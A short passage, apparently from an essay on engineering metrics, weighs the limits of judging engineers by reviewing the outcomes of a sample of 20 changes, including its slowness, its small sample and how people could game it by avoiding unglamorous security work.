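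Reviewing 20 changes might take an afternoon, and the results arrive too late to guide this week's work. Terkowitz concedes that outcomes are slow to appear and hard to measure or separate from other trends. A sample of 20 is also too small to rank individual engineers. People can game this measure too, by choosing small, safe features they know someone will use and avoiding security or reliability work that users never notice, although scoring well still requires building something that somebody wants.
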